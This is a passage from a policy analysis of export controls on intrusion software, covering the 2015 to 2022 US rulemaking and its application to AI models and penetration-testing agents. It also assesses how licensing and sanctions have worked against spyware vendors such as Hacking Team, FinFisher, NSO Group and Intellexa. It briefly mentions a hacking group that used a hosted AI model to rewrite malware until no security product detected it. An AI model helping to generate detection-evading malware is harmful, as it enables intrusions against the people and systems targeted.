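Researchers also objected that the controls would hinder work with foreign colleagues. Under the deemed export rule, an American company would have needed a licence before a German engineer in its own office could read certain research notes. Google told BIS that it might need thousands of licences, perhaps tens of thousands.

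Critics also saw a precedent in the 1990s, when the US treated strong encryption as a munition and pushed American companies to ship weakened software abroad. The government spent three years investigating the programmer Phil Zimmermann after his encryption program PGP spread to other countries. It dropped most of those controls in 2000, but in March 2015 researchers showed how attackers could still trick modern browsers into using the old weakened keys.

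### BIS's clarification and Privacy International's defence

BIS tried to reassure critics that summer by publishing answers to their questions. It said, as its FAQs still do, that the rule did not control exploits or information about the discovery of a vulnerability, so BIS would not ask companies to hand over their zero-days. The rule also would not make hacking a crime, because export regulations cover goods, software and technology but not services.

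Privacy International also thought much of the alarm came from misreading the controls. It had argued since they were agreed that they targeted the systems governments use to run spyware, and that malware and exploits were deliberately left out. It saw the controls as one of the few legal means of holding companies like Gamma to account.

BIS and Privacy International were right about exploits, and some of the more excited commentary of 2015 was wrong, but the researchers had the better case on technology. BIS now accepts in its FAQs that when a researcher privately sends an exploit to a foreign vendor, the accompanying explanation may fall under the technology entry. The researcher avoids the control only because of an exclusion for vulnerability disclosure, which did not exist in 2015.

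BIS could have written such an exclusion into American law on its own, but the technology entry came from the Wassenaar list, which members had promised to implement, and other countries' versions would still have affected American researchers abroad. In September 2015 Hewlett-Packard withdrew from a phone-hacking contest in Tokyo that it usually sponsored, because Japan's version of the rules was difficult to comply with. In March 2016 the Commerce Department told industry groups that the US would renegotiate at Wassenaar.

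### What changed in 2017

The 2016 talks did not settle the matter. In December 2017, the members published a revised text with three significant changes, which BIS lists in its 2021 rule.

The most important change is a note that excludes vulnerability disclosure and cyber incident response from the technology entries. Vulnerability disclosure means identifying or reporting a vulnerability to the people responsible for fixing it, or analysing it with them, in order to get it fixed. Cyber incident response means exchanging necessary information about an incident with the people responsible for dealing with it. The Texan researcher can now write to the German company without a licence. Under a second note, the authorities can still check that people who rely on the exclusion qualify for it.

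The members also changed "operation" and "communication with" to "command and control" in the entries for systems and software. The new wording excludes a defender's server that collects connections from infected machines to count them, because the server communicates with intrusion software but doesn't command it.

The last change excludes software that only delivers updates, provided the device's owner authorises the update and the updated software is not itself intrusion software or a tool for controlling it.

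Some researchers were still dissatisfied when BIS asked for comments again in 2021. They pointed out that both definitions require the recipient to be responsible for a fix. But much useful exchange is between researchers who are simply interested in a technique. BIS replied that the entries did not cover much of what these commenters described, such as accounts of attackers' tactics or lists of vulnerable products (Federal Register, 2022). It left the definitions unchanged and explained its interpretation in the FAQs.

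### The US rule of 2021 and 2022

The US published its version of the controls on 21 October 2021, almost eight years after the Wassenaar decision. The rule took effect on 7 March 2022, and BIS revised it that May. The basic licence requirement still covers most of the world, but a new exemption, License Exception Authorized Cybersecurity Exports (ACE), makes the rule tolerable by letting exporters skip the licence for most recipients.

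Whether ACE applies depends on the recipient and the country. American export law sorts countries into groups. Groups E:1 and E:2 contain embargoed states such as Iran, North Korea and Cuba. Group D:1 lists countries that raise national security concerns, including China and Russia, and D:5 lists those under a US arms embargo. Groups D:2 to D:4 cover concerns about nuclear, chemical, biological and missile technology, and include several American partners. This table shows how ACE applies to intrusion-related items, based on the Code of Federal Regulations' *Authorized Cybersecurity Exports (ACE)*.

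| Recipient | Iran, North Korea, Cuba | China, Russia and others in D:1 or D:5 | United Arab Emirates, Israel and others only in D:2 to D:4 | Most other countries, such as Germany |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government body, or anyone acting for one | Licence | Licence | Licence | No licence |
| Bank, insurer, hospital or subsidiary of a US company | Licence | No licence | No licence | No licence |
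| Any other company or person | Licence | Licence, except for vulnerability disclosure or incident response | No licence | No licence |

A few narrow exceptions apply to Cyprus, Israel and Taiwan. Their national incident response teams can receive these items, and their police and courts can receive traces of an attack on a bank, insurer, hospital or US subsidiary.

The "no licence" cells depend on ACE, which does not apply if the exporter knows, or has reason to know, that someone will use the item on a computer system without its owner's permission. Knowledge legally includes wilful avoidance of the facts, so an exporter can't get round this by not asking.

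"Government end user" includes state research institutes, as well as telephone companies, airports and railways in which a government holds 25% or more of the votes. But banks, insurers and hospitals never count as government, even if the state owns them. Read literally, the rules would let an American company sell a testing tool to a Chinese state-owned bank without a licence, but it would need one to sell to a private Chinese games company.

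The category also covers individuals who act for a government, and one company objected that it would have to look into every foreign researcher's connections before talking to them. BIS agreed that exporters would sometimes have to do this but kept the rule, since a government could otherwise obtain the tools through a private person. It referred exporters to its existing "Know Your Customer" guidance and refused to write a special version for the security industry. An exporter has to work out whether a freelance researcher in Dubai is working for a government, but would not have had to do so for the two Hunan students, because almost every private recipient in China needs a licence too.

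The current rules restrict sharing with foreign colleagues much less than the 2015 proposal would have. ACE covers deemed exports to most foreign employees, including a Chinese engineer at an American security firm, unless the employee comes from an embargoed country or acts for one of the listed governments. The exception is narrower when government officials are involved. BIS's FAQs describe an American specialist who plans to train the incident responders of a partner company in a D:1 country. The training needs no licence if only the company's staff attend, but it does if local officials or their consultants also attend and will receive controlled items.

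BIS expected the rule to produce about 170 extra licence applications a year, at a total paperwork cost of $2,520. One commenter called that a gross underestimate, which seems likely because the figure covers filling in the forms but not legal fees for working out whether a form is needed. Nobody offered another figure. BIS received only twelve comments, compared with almost 300 in 2015, and most of the original objections had weakened by then.

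### Three AI products under the present text

BIS wrote its FAQs for human testers and does not mention AI agents in them, so the answers below are inferences from the general rules. The most important entry, 4D004, now covers software specially designed or modified to generate, deliver, or command and control intrusion software.

An exporter first has to determine whether the transaction is an export of something the regulations cover. If it is, the exporter then has to determine whether the product fits 4D004, which usually depends on whether it is "specially designed". The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Definitions of Terms* defines that phrase in two stages. The first covers software whose development gave it properties "peculiarly responsible" for the function that the entry describes. The second releases software on several grounds, one of which is that the developer made it as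 general-purpose software. The developer has to prove this with documents from the time of development.

BIS illustrates the first stage with a garage door opener. The control list has an entry for devices that set off explosive charges electrically. Someone could use a garage door opener's electrical signal to set off a bomb, but the opener is not specially designed for that, because it has only the range and coding a garage door needs. A transmitter with the long range and special signals that blasting caps require would be specially designed.

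Suppose a customer in Singapore uses a hosted general-purpose model like GPT-6 Astra over the internet. On BIS's traditional view, this is not an export. BIS's FAQs state that running testing software from a US server for an overseas client is not an export, and the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites three BIS opinions that treat remote access to cloud software the same way. The June 2026 order on Claude departed from those opinions. If the traditional view holds, the question of special design does not arise.

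If the company installs a copy of the model in the customer's data centre in Singapore, it has sent the model's weights across a border, but it is not obvious whether they count as software. "Software" means a collection of programs, and weights are a very large set of numbers. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) gave the weights of certain advanced closed models a separate entry, classified as technology, but BIS never enforced that rule and rescinded it in November 2026.

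If the copy does count as software, whether 4D004 covers it depends on the term "specially designed." A capable model can generate intrusion software, but it does so mostly with the same abilities that let it write and debug any other program. In that respect it resembles the garage door opener, and its developer could also claim the release for general-purpose software. The model is therefore probably outside 4D004.

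It would be much harder to argue that the entry does not cover a special version of the model. If the developer trained the model further on exploit-writing so that it got past the defences named in the definition more often, the training would have produced exactly the properties the entry describes. The entry also covers software "modified" for the purpose, so the original model's generality would not help much. The main evidence would be the developer's own records, and a training plan with a target for working exploits would weaken the developer's case.

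A vendor may sell a penetration-testing agent that clients install on their own machines and point at their own networks. The model behind it may be an ordinary one. The item to classify is the vendor's program, which assigns tasks, launches attacks and tracks the machines it has taken over.

If the agent only scans for weaknesses and writes a report, it falls outside 4D004, as do port scanners and similar tools. If it launches exploits that evade antivirus software, takes data and directs the compromised machines, it looks like a standard case of what 4D004 covers. The vendor can't call it general-purpose, since the design documents and advertising will show what it is for.

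A vendor whose agent makes no effort to hide could still be selling a controlled product. BIS writes in its FAQs that a testing tool "not designed to avoid detection" by monitoring tools would not be controlled. But the definition of intrusion software also covers defeating protective countermeasures, which many modern exploits have to do.

If a testing product has working encryption of the listed kinds, BIS classifies it as an encryption item, and the encryption rules replace ACE. Professional control software usually encrypts its traffic, so many commercial agents will fall under the encryption rules. At first, vendors could have added encryption to escape ACE's ban on sales for unauthorised hacking, but the Federal Register notice of May 2022 put the same ban into the exception for encryption products. Under either set of rules, selling such an agent to a Chinese or Emirati intelligence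 service requires a licence.

How the vendor delivers the agent also matters. If the vendor keeps the agent on its own servers in the US and attacks the client's network from there, at the client's request, it exports nothing. If an employee flies to the client with the agent on a laptop, a separate exception for tools of the trade usually applies.

Public agent frameworks such as PentAGI are not subject to the regulations because they are published, even though they were designed for breaking into computers. If a company in Virginia adds a private module that hides the agent from antivirus software and sells the result abroad, the new module is unpublished, so the company is in the same position as the commercial vendor.

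The clearest example of the "generation" in 4D004 is probably GTG-20006's system for rewriting its malware until no security product detected it. An American vendor would need a licence to sell such a system to the Russian government. But the group built it for its own use, partly with a hosted model, so there was no vendor to apply for a licence.

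## Has export licensing kept hacking tools from abusive governments?

Governments that cannot build hacking tools can buy them from companies, which usually need a licence to export them. The best-documented sellers are Hacking Team, FinFisher and NSO Group. All three sold spyware that lets a police force or intelligence service read what is on a person's phone or computer and listen through its microphone, and all three companies' spyware was found on the devices of journalists and dissidents. Italy approved Hacking Team's exports to dozens of countries at once, Germany approved no exports by FinFisher, and Israel decided on each NSO Group sale separately.

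### Hacking Team and the licence for 46 countries

In March 2014, Privacy International wrote to the Italian export authorities with evidence that Sudan, Saudi Arabia and Egypt were using software from the Milan company Hacking Team, according to the group's *Hacking Team's Global License Revoked by Italian Export Authorities*. The EU had not yet adopted the 2013 controls, so the group asked for a "catch-all" order, which requires a licence for a product that is not on the control list. The ministry imposed one that autumn, but lifted it within weeks after Hacking Team complained to its contacts in government that the order would ruin the company.

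After the EU controls took effect at the end of 2014, Hacking Team needed permission for any sale outside the EU. On 3 April 2015 the ministry gave it a global licence, which let it sell in 46 countries without asking again. Help Net Security's *Hacking Team's global export license revoked* lists Azerbaijan, Bahrain, Egypt, Ethiopia and Kazakhstan among them. Ethiopia's government had already used the spyware against opposition members and journalists abroad, according to Human Rights Watch's *Looking the Other Way* (2026).

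In July 2015 a hacker published about 400 gigabytes of Hacking Team's files, including contracts, invoices and emails. The company's customers included government agencies in Egypt, Ethiopia and Sudan. One invoice charged Sudan's intelligence service €480,000 in 2012, and UN investigators had spent months trying to find out whether the company had sold there. Many of these customers had signed up before the company needed a licence, so the leak is poor evidence that licensing failed to stop them. The emails are more useful for judging the ministry, because they show how the company got the 2014 order lifted.

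The ministry withdrew the global licence in spring 2016, about nine months after the leak. iTnews' *Hacking Team loses open-ended export license* reports that the licence had two years left to run. The ministry gave "changed political circumstances" in some of the company's markets as its reason and named no country. Democracy Digest's *Hacking Team penalized for Regeni murder* quotes a Financial Times report that linked the timing to the murder in Cairo of the Italian researcher Giulio Regeni, which had badly damaged Italy's relations with Egypt. The company could still sell freely inside the EU and apply for other sales one at a time. *Italy's Hacking Team has license to sell abroad curbed* (2016) reports that the company's spokesman said it expected to get those approvals.

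### FinFisher and the customs office that did not exist

Germany, by contrast, has issued no export licences for surveillance software since 2015, according to *After criminal complaint by civil society organizations*, published by the European Center for Constitutional and Human Rights, a Berlin legal charity. Yet up-to-date copies of FinSpy, the main product of the Munich company FinFisher, kept appearing in Egypt, Myanmar and Turkey. In 2017, a copy appeared on a fake website aimed at supporters of a Turkish opposition protest march.

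ECCHR and three other organisations filed a criminal complaint. They had to show that the Turkish copy came from FinFisher and that the company had exported it after the licence requirement began, since earlier sales were legal. Prosecutors searched 15 properties, and in May 2023 they charged four former executives with illegally selling the software to Turkey's secret services, according to DW's *Germany charges executives for selling spyware to Turkey* (2023).

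The prosecutors' case centres on a contract signed in January 2015, within weeks of the new EU controls taking effect. It was worth €5.04 million, and the buyer was Turkey's National Intelligence Organisation, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Germany prosecutor indicted FinFisher managers*. Export Compliance Daily's *Germany Charges Spyware Firm With Violating Dual-Use Export Controls* (2023) reports that the paperwork instead named a Bulgarian company as the seller and a non-existent "General Directorate for Customs Control" in Ankara as the buyer. Prosecutors say the executives knew they needed a licence and had none from Germany or Bulgaria.

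If the allegations are right, Germany's refusal to grant a license was an obstacle, because FinFisher went to some trouble to get round it. But the software still reached Turkey, and the charges came eight years after the contract. FinFisher had declared bankruptcy the year before the charges, as WorldECR's *Four indicted in Germany for violating export controls on surveillance software* (2023) notes.

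### NSO Group and Israel's shorter list

NSO Group makes Pegasus, which can infect some phones without the owner clicking on anything. The company needs a licence from Israel's Defence Ministry for its exports, so the government knew about sales that later caused scandals. The reported buyers of NSO's tools include Mexico, Morocco, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates.

Israel also used the licences as a foreign policy tool. The New York Times reported in 2022 that the ministry had refused to renew Saudi Arabia's licence in 2020 because of abuses, and that Israel restored it after the Saudi crown prince phoned Benjamin Netanyahu, then prime minister.

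In November 2021, four months after newspapers around the world published an investigation into Pegasus, Israel cut the list of countries to which its companies could sell such tools from 102 to 37. Most of the remaining countries were in Western Europe and North America, and the four countries above were all removed, according to Orbach's *Israel defense ministry slashes cyber export list, drops Saudi Arabia, UAE* (2021). Israel's defence ministry would not confirm that it had revoked any existing licence (Euronews, 2021). In December it said buyers would also have to promise to use the tools only against terrorism and serious crime. Israel could revoke the licences of buyers who broke the promise and shut down their systems, according to DW's *Israel monitoring cyber exports closer* (2021).

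The technology had not changed in 2021, and Israel could have removed these countries from the list years earlier. It acted only when keeping them there had become more damaging diplomatically. The United States blacklisted NSO that same month.

### What the EU's figures show

The EU publishes yearly licensing totals for "cyber-surveillance items", which include spyware and equipment for tapping phone networks and searching seized devices. The European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026) lists 293 licences and 13 refusals in 2024, down from 330 and 20 in 2023. Companies filed 320 applications in 2024, covering 71 destinations. Of these, 233 were for telecommunications interception systems and only 18 were for intrusion software, the category that would include most AI hacking agents.

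That is one refusal for every 23 licences, compared with one for about every 38 individual licences for other goods with both civilian and military uses, so officials seem somewhat stricter about surveillance. But the rate is hard to interpret. Companies may not apply for sales they expect the government to refuse, which would make licensing look weaker than it is. They may also sell without applying, as FinFisher allegedly did, and those sales don't appear in the figures.

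The totals also don't show which technology went to which country, because guidelines the Commission issued in 2024 have member states report the types of technology and the destinations separately. Nobody can tell from the published figures whether Rwanda bought spyware or a forensic kit. The Commission told Human Rights Watch that so few companies sell these products that a combined table might identify the sellers. Human Rights Watch had already asked all 27 governments for their data, and seven supplied it. France, Germany, Greece, Italy and Spain, which include some of the largest exporters, refused or did not answer.

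### How many governments have bought such tools

At least 74 governments bought spyware or digital forensics technology from commercial firms between 2011 and 2023, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2023), an American research institute. It classed 44 of these governments as autocracies, and 56 of the 74 bought from firms based in or connected to Israel.

British intelligence has published higher estimates of how many countries have bought commercial hacking tools. Its estimate was 80 in 2023, The Record reported that year, and about 100 by April 2026, according to SC Media UK's *State hackers eclipse criminal gangs in UK attacks*.

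The Carnegie and British numbers don't form a single trend. Carnegie relied on public evidence and included forensic tools, which work only when the police have the phone, whereas the British figure comes from intelligence that outsiders can't check. The rise from 80 to 100 is more informative, though better detection might explain part of it. Nobody knows how many governments would have bought these tools without licensing. Still, about half of the world's states found a seller while the controls applied, so a determined buyer evidently has options.

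### Why licences have not stopped more sales

The government that issues the licence often wants the sale to go ahead. Italian police and intelligence agencies used Hacking Team's software, and a regional government's investment fund owned part of the company. Poland licensed interception systems for Rwanda in 2023, although Rwandan authorities had used Pegasus against journalists and dissidents since at least 2017. The Polish ministry told Human Rights Watch that it had checked for a risk of misuse and found none. EU governments are supposed to refuse a licence where there is a clear risk of internal repression, but each one judges the risk for itself.

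Export licensing is also weak because a vendor can choose which government to ask for a licence. *Novalpina Capital claims NSO Group received export licences from Bulgaria & Cyprus* (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, 2019) reports that NSO's owner at the time, Novalpina Capital, said Bulgaria and Cyprus had issued NSO with export licences, and that both countries denied it. *Bulgaria was the European gate for NSO Group's spying software* (KInsights, a Bulgarian newspaper's English service, 2021) reports that the permit came through Circles, NSO's sister company in Bulgaria, which makes phone-tracking and interception systems.

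Human Rights Watch's *Bulgaria Licensed Surveillance Exports to Rights Violators* (2026) draws on licensing records from 2018 to 2023 and lists 15 countries for which Bulgaria licensed Circles' products, including Azerbaijan, Bahrain, Mexico, Morocco and the United Arab Emirates. The last three are among the countries that Israel dropped in 2021. Circles' tools are not Pegasus, some of the licences may be older than Israel's decision, and a licence doesn't prove that the company delivered anything. But a buyer that had lost one half of the group as a supplier could, at least in principle, turn to the other. Bulgaria's economy minister replied that the country does not allow exports that conflict with its human rights commitments, and the Commission said that licensing decisions are solely up to member states.

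EU governments tell each other about refusals, and they are meant to consult before approving a sale that another member state has turned down. This doesn't help when a vendor goes straight to a more lenient country, because there is no refusal to share. Brokers and resellers also make it harder to see who is selling to whom, and the Atlantic Council's *Mythical Beasts* (2026) identifies them as a gap in current policy.

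Officials also sometimes approve a seller without looking at its buyers, as they did when they gave Hacking Team a global licence. Global licences accounted for 47% of the value of the dual-use trade that EU governments authorised in 2024. To get one, a company has to submit a programme of internal checks. Such a licence is reasonable for a firm that ships the same pumps to the same factories every month. But the danger of spyware depends almost entirely on the customer, and a global licence leaves the company to decide whether the customer is acceptable.

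The rules' definitions leave out some products. The Swedish company MSAB sells devices that get past a phone's lock and copy its contents, and according to trade data it has exported them to India every year since 2023. Sweden's export authority told Human Rights Watch that such devices may fall outside the cyber-surveillance category because they are not specially designed for covert surveillance.

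Finally, officials rarely see what happens after delivery. They can read the contract and the buyer's promises, but the buyer chooses the targets and keeps them secret. In 2024, EU governments had the equivalent of 415 full-time staff administering export controls on more than 1,800 items, and spyware is a tiny part of that list. Most of the known abuses came to light because researchers or journalists examined victims' phones, often years later. Israel's threat to shut down systems therefore depends on someone outside the government noticing the misuse. The provider of a hosted AI model is much better placed to see misuse.

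### What licensing has achieved

The strongest evidence in favour of licensing is the FinFisher prosecution, because without the rule there would have been no crime to charge. Prosecutors elsewhere have had to rely on other laws. In February 2026 a Greek court convicted four executives linked to Intellexa, which sold the spyware Predator, of illegal access to computers and breaches of data protection and telecommunications secrecy (Rijtano, 2026, *Spied on by governments with Israeli spyware*). Thanasis Koukakis, a Greek journalist and one of the victims, waited almost five years for the ruling. In France, executives of the company once called Amesys face charges of complicity in torture over sales to Libya and Egypt, which they deny.

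Those cases needed victims whom the court could connect to the company. An export offence is complete once the vendor sends the software abroad without a licence, even if the people it was used on are in a Turkish prison or never learn they were watched. This makes an export charge more practical against a vendor whose customers are all abroad, though someone still has to find the software and trace it to the vendor.

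Licensing also creates records. The Bulgarian files name the products, the destinations and the kinds of client, and they exist only because Circles had to apply. They have embarrassed Bulgaria and the Commission, but there is no sign yet that they have changed what Bulgaria approves. The leak of Hacking Team's email did more damage to that company, but regulators can't rely on hackers to expose companies.

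The effect of the refusals is harder to judge. EU governments turned down 33 applications in 2023 and 2024, and some of the intended buyers may have gone without such tools. But the published figures don't identify the buyers, so nobody outside the licensing offices can check whether they bought something similar elsewhere.

Exporting governments keep some control over spyware after they license its sale. Phone makers keep fixing the flaws that spyware depends on, so a product like Pegasus soon stops working unless the vendor supplies new exploits. The dispute over Saudi Arabia's licence mattered because the Saudis already had Pegasus and needed Israel's permission to keep it running. A government that refuses to license updates can disable a tool it should never have approved, provided that the vendor obeys and the customer cannot find new exploits itself.

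## What have sanctions on spyware vendors achieved?

NSO Group and Hacking Team exported from Israel and Italy, so the United States could not refuse them export licences. It could still make business harder for vendors like them, because they buy American technology, rely on Western investors and want American customers. The Biden administration did this between 2021 and 2024, and the Trump administration has since undone part of it.

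### What each measure forbids

| Date | Measure | Whom it targets | What it forbids |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | Entity List | NSO Group and Candiru | Sending them American goods, software or technology without a licence |
| March 2023 | Executive Order 14093 | US government agencies | Using commercial spyware that poses certain risks |
| July 2023 | Entity List | Intellexa and Cytrox | The same as for NSO Group |
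| February 2024 | Visa restrictions | People involved in misusing spyware, and their close relatives | Travelling to the United States |
| March and September 2024 | Blocking sanctions | Seven people and six companies linked to Intellexa | Almost all dealings with Americans |

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added NSO and Candiru, a smaller Israeli vendor, to its Entity List because both had supplied spyware to foreign governments that used it against officials, journalists, activists and embassy staff, according to the bureau's *Commerce Adds NSO Group and Other Foreign Companies to Entity List* (2021). It added two other companies the same day, one of them the Russian firm Positive Technologies. The Commerce Department accused these two of trafficking in tools for breaking into networks, according to Bing's *U.S. blacklists Israeli hacking tool vendor NSO Group* (2021).

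In *Addition of Certain Entities to the Entity List* (2021), BIS adopted a presumption of denial for licences to sell to any of the four companies. NSO could no longer freely buy American servers or, more seriously for a spyware maker, an American researcher's private work on an unpublished software flaw. But Americans could still buy from NSO, lend it money and invest in it, and the listing covered only the legal entities BIS named.

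The executive order addresses demand by barring agencies from operational use of commercial spyware that poses "significant counterintelligence or security risks" to the government or "significant risks of improper use" by foreigners. Lee, Brown and Ansari (2025), three Democratic members of Congress, quote this clause. The order does not bar an agency from using a product that the agency concludes poses neither risk.

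Cytrox first developed Predator, the phone spyware that Intellexa sells. Messieh (2024), in *Markets matter*, describes Intellexa as a web of holding companies and vendors. Listing two names in such a web achieves little, which may be why the Treasury then sanctioned individuals. Under its rules, any company at least half owned by blocked people is also blocked, whatever its name. The Treasury's sanctions were the first American sanctions over the misuse of phone spyware, according to Insurance Journal's *US Lifts Sanctions on Trio Accused of Work on ‘Predator’ Spyware* (2026).

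The visa restrictions are the hardest measure to assess. The State Department first applied them to 13 people in April 2024 without naming anyone, so outsiders can't tell whether any of the 13 changed jobs.

### NSO's losses

NSO was already in trouble when BIS listed it. It owed about $500 million from a 2019 buyout, and the newspaper investigation of July 2021 had made Pegasus notorious. After the listing, the man NSO had just chosen as its next chief executive resigned within about a week, and the credit-rating agency Moody's warned that the company might default. In 2022 NSO cut about 100 of its 700 jobs, and the American defence contractor L3Harris ended talks to buy its technology after the White House objected. In 2023 NSO's lenders foreclosed, and control passed to Omri Lavie, one of the founders. At a trial in 2025 NSO's chief executive testified that the company had lost about $9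 million in 2023 and $12 million in 2024.

Stars and Stripes (2025) reported that the listing had "significantly dented" NSO's fortunes. That seems right, but nobody can say how much of the damage the listing caused, because Israel shortened its own list of permitted markets in the same month and Apple also sued NSO. The L3Harris episode is the clearest case of American pressure having an effect, because the White House deterred an interested buyer.

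NSO's lobbying suggests that the listing hurts. Michigan Public's *What we know about how the U.S. government uses spyware* (2026) reports that the company has spent close to $8 million lobbying the US government since 2020, and that its biggest priority is thought to be getting off the list. That is a lot of money for a company that was losing $12 million a year.

Sale prices are another rough guide to the sanctions' effect. In 2025 American investors reportedly paid tens of millions of dollars for NSO, which the 2019 buyout had valued at about $1 billion. In late 2024 an American private equity firm reportedly paid $500 million or more for Paragon Solutions, an Israeli-founded rival that was never on the Entity List. Paragon also had a cleaner reputation at the time and faced no large court case, so NSO's listing explains only part of the difference.

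None of this stopped governments from using Pegasus. In March 2025 Amnesty International reported that someone had tried to infect two Serbian journalists' phones with it the month before. Candiru also survived. Recorded Future, an American security company that tracks spyware vendors' servers, reported in August 2025 that several groups of Candiru's servers still looked active, including some it linked to Hungary and Saudi Arabia.

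Candiru had changed its registered name several times before it was listed in 2021, so its name changes are not evidence that the listing worked. Its change of owner in 2025 is more telling, because an American investment firm, Integrity Partners, reportedly bought it for about $30 million and moved its assets to a new company that was not on the list.

Positive Technologies is a useful comparison with NSO because BIS listed both companies on the same day, and the Treasury had imposed blocking sanctions on Positive Technologies seven months earlier. The company sells mainly to Russian customers. It floated its shares on the Moscow stock exchange in December 2021, and its sales roughly doubled the next year. The departure of Western security companies from Russia after the invasion of Ukraine helped it a great deal, but even blocking sanctions, which are harsher than a BIS listing, evidently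 did little harm to a company with its customers and investors in Russia.

### Intellexa after the sanctions

Recorded Future saw a sharp drop in Predator's activity in spring 2024, soon after the first Treasury sanctions. By September the servers were back, with an extra layer of machines to hide which country each customer was in. In June 2025 Recorded Future reported a customer in Mozambique that it had not seen before.

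The sanctions may not have caused even the pause. Security researchers had published details of Predator's servers days before the Treasury acted, and any operator would have taken those servers down. The evidence fits an operation that was disrupted for some months, whatever the cause, and then resumed more carefully.

Google similarly reported in December 2025 that Intellexa was behind 15 of the roughly 70 zero-days its researchers had caught in real attacks since 2021, and that the company was still finding or buying new ones. That work is expensive, so Intellexa evidently still had money coming in.

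The sanctions made it legally dangerous for banks and Western partners to deal with Intellexa's named staff, but there is no public account of how much business Intellexa lost as a result. The company is privately held across several countries and, unlike NSO, has not been through an American trial that made its finances public.

The market is also much larger than the handful of companies under sanctions. *Mythical Beasts and where to find them* (Messieh, 2024) maps 435 connected entities in 42 countries, including vendors, suppliers, investors and holding companies. People who leave one vendor often start or join another. British intelligence has counted a rising number of countries with commercial hacking tools, which suggests that the American measures did not shrink the market as a whole, though it might have grown faster without them.

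### The reversals of 2025 and 2026

In May 2025, Trump administration officials told reporters that NSO would stay on the Entity List and that the executive order would stand, according to Stars and Stripes. Later policy changes affected the vendors in different ways.

Paragon was the first to benefit. It makes Graphite, which can break into a phone without the owner clicking on anything. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) signed a $2 million contract with the company in September 2024. The Biden administration stopped work on the contract in October to check whether it complied with the executive order, and ICE reactivated it in August 2025, according to a letter from Senator Gary Peters published by the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee (2026). By then, WhatsApp had found that Paragon's customers had targeted more than 90 of its users, and independent researchers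 had confirmed that the phones of journalists and activists in Italy had been infected.

Paragon had also become American. Its new owner, AE Industrial Partners, merged it with a US company called REDLattice. Quintin, a technologist at the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, called the contract an end run around the order, which he reads as a ban on spyware under foreign control. The order's wording is about risk, and an American owner reduces the risk that a foreign government can see what US agents are doing. But it doesn't protect journalists from being spied on by the foreign customers that came with the company.

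ICE closed out the Paragon contract in January 2026. On 1 April its acting director, Todd Lyons, acknowledged that he had approved the use of spyware against foreign terrorist groups and fentanyl traffickers, but he did not name the product. He wrote that ICE complied with the executive order. In May the Department of Homeland Security said that ICE had no relationship with Paragon, and critics asked whose spyware ICE was using instead (Joffe-Block, 2026). ICE might have bought Graphite through a reseller, bought something else, or lost access.

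Outsiders have learned little about this. 404 Media sued for the contract records and received heavily redacted copies, after ICE let Paragon request redactions. Peters wrote in July that his staff had been requesting a briefing since December and still had no substantive answer. He also asked for the reports that the executive order requires agencies to send to the president's national security adviser. The order relies on agencies to judge themselves, and those reports are the main way to check whether they do so honestly.

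On 30 December 2025 the Treasury removed three people linked to Intellexa from its sanctions list. According to a letter from several senators published by the Office of Senator Bennet (2026), one was a specialist in setting up offshore companies who had held leadership posts at several Intellexa entities, another owned the company with the distribution rights to Predator, and the third had been a top executive. The senators complained that the Treasury had given the committee no briefing or justification.

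An American official told Reuters that the removals followed a routine petition and that the three had shown they had separated from Intellexa. Separation would be a good reason to lift sanctions, since people have little incentive to leave a company if they stay under sanctions anyway. But the Treasury published no evidence of the separation, and The Record could not establish whether the three still held their old positions. Less than two months after the removals, one of them was among those the Greek court convicted. The removals did not affect the sanctions on Intellexa's founder, Tal Dilian, or its companies.

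NSO is still trying to get off the Entity List. David Friedman, who was Donald Trump's bankruptcy lawyer and later his ambassador to Israel, became its chairman in late 2025, soon after the American investors bought it. The chief executive and Lavie, the last founder still at the company, left, according to *Critics pan spyware maker NSO's transparency claims*. Friedman promised on his first day to have NSO removed from the list and called the Biden administration's decision to list it political, according to Kahana's *Ex-US ambassador targets Biden blacklist in first day as NSO president* (2025). Tech Policy Press adds that he wants to recruit American law enforcement agencies as customers.

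He had not succeeded by mid-2026. BIS made no changes to the Entity List between October 2025 and June 2026, the longest gap in more than a decade, according to Zawya's *US holds off blacklisting China's DeepSeek*. NSO therefore stayed on the list, and more than 100 firms that officials considered security risks were not added.

In September 2026, lawmakers from both parties urged the Treasury to sanction three Indian hack-for-hire groups, which break into accounts for paying clients (Starks, *Lawmakers call on Treasury to sanction hackers-for-hire*, 2026). The groups' alleged targets include the wife of a Republican Senate candidate. The executive order remains in force, but the administration has shown more interest in buying spyware than in punishing those who sell it.

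### WhatsApp's lawsuit

In October 2019 Meta's WhatsApp sued NSO, which had used a flaw in WhatsApp's voice calls that May to install Pegasus on about 1,400 devices. Rijo (2026) reports in *WhatsApp loses contempt bid against NSO over 23 alleged spyware accounts* that Judge Phyllis Hamilton ruled in December 2024 that NSO had broken federal and Californian computer crime laws and WhatsApp's terms of service. In May 2025 a jury awarded WhatsApp $444,719 for its actual losses and $167.3 million in punitive damages (Rijo, 2026).

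Hamilton cut the punitive damages that October to nine times the actual losses, or about $4 million. The original amount would probably have bankrupted NSO, while the reduced amount is roughly half of what the company has spent on lobbying.

On the same day, the judge issued a permanent injunction, which worried NSO more. It bars the company from developing, using or selling any technology that interacts with WhatsApp, and from creating WhatsApp accounts, without WhatsApp's written permission. NSO must also delete code that depends on WhatsApp and disable customers' access to it. NSO had told the judge that such an order could "force NSO out of business", according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. Companies tend to exaggerate in such filings, but WhatsApp has billions of users, and a way into it is worth a lot to a spyware vendor.

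NSO appealed, and in May 2026 eleven civil society groups asked the appeals court to keep the injunction (Committee to Protect Journalists, *CPJ, partners file amicus brief to protect encryption from Pegasus spyware*, 2026). In August NSO was still filing arguments against the injunction, the punitive damages and the ruling on WhatsApp's terms of service (MLex, *NSO pushes to vacate fee award to WhatsApp in US spyware litigation*, 2026).

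In June 2026 WhatsApp asked Hamilton to hold NSO in contempt and impose escalating fines, alleging that NSO had begun violating the injunction "almost immediately" (The Wire, 2026). WhatsApp's evidence was a statement by Andrew Blaich, an investigator at Meta, who said he had found 23 new accounts whose registration patterns, devices and links to known NSO servers matched NSO's earlier testing.

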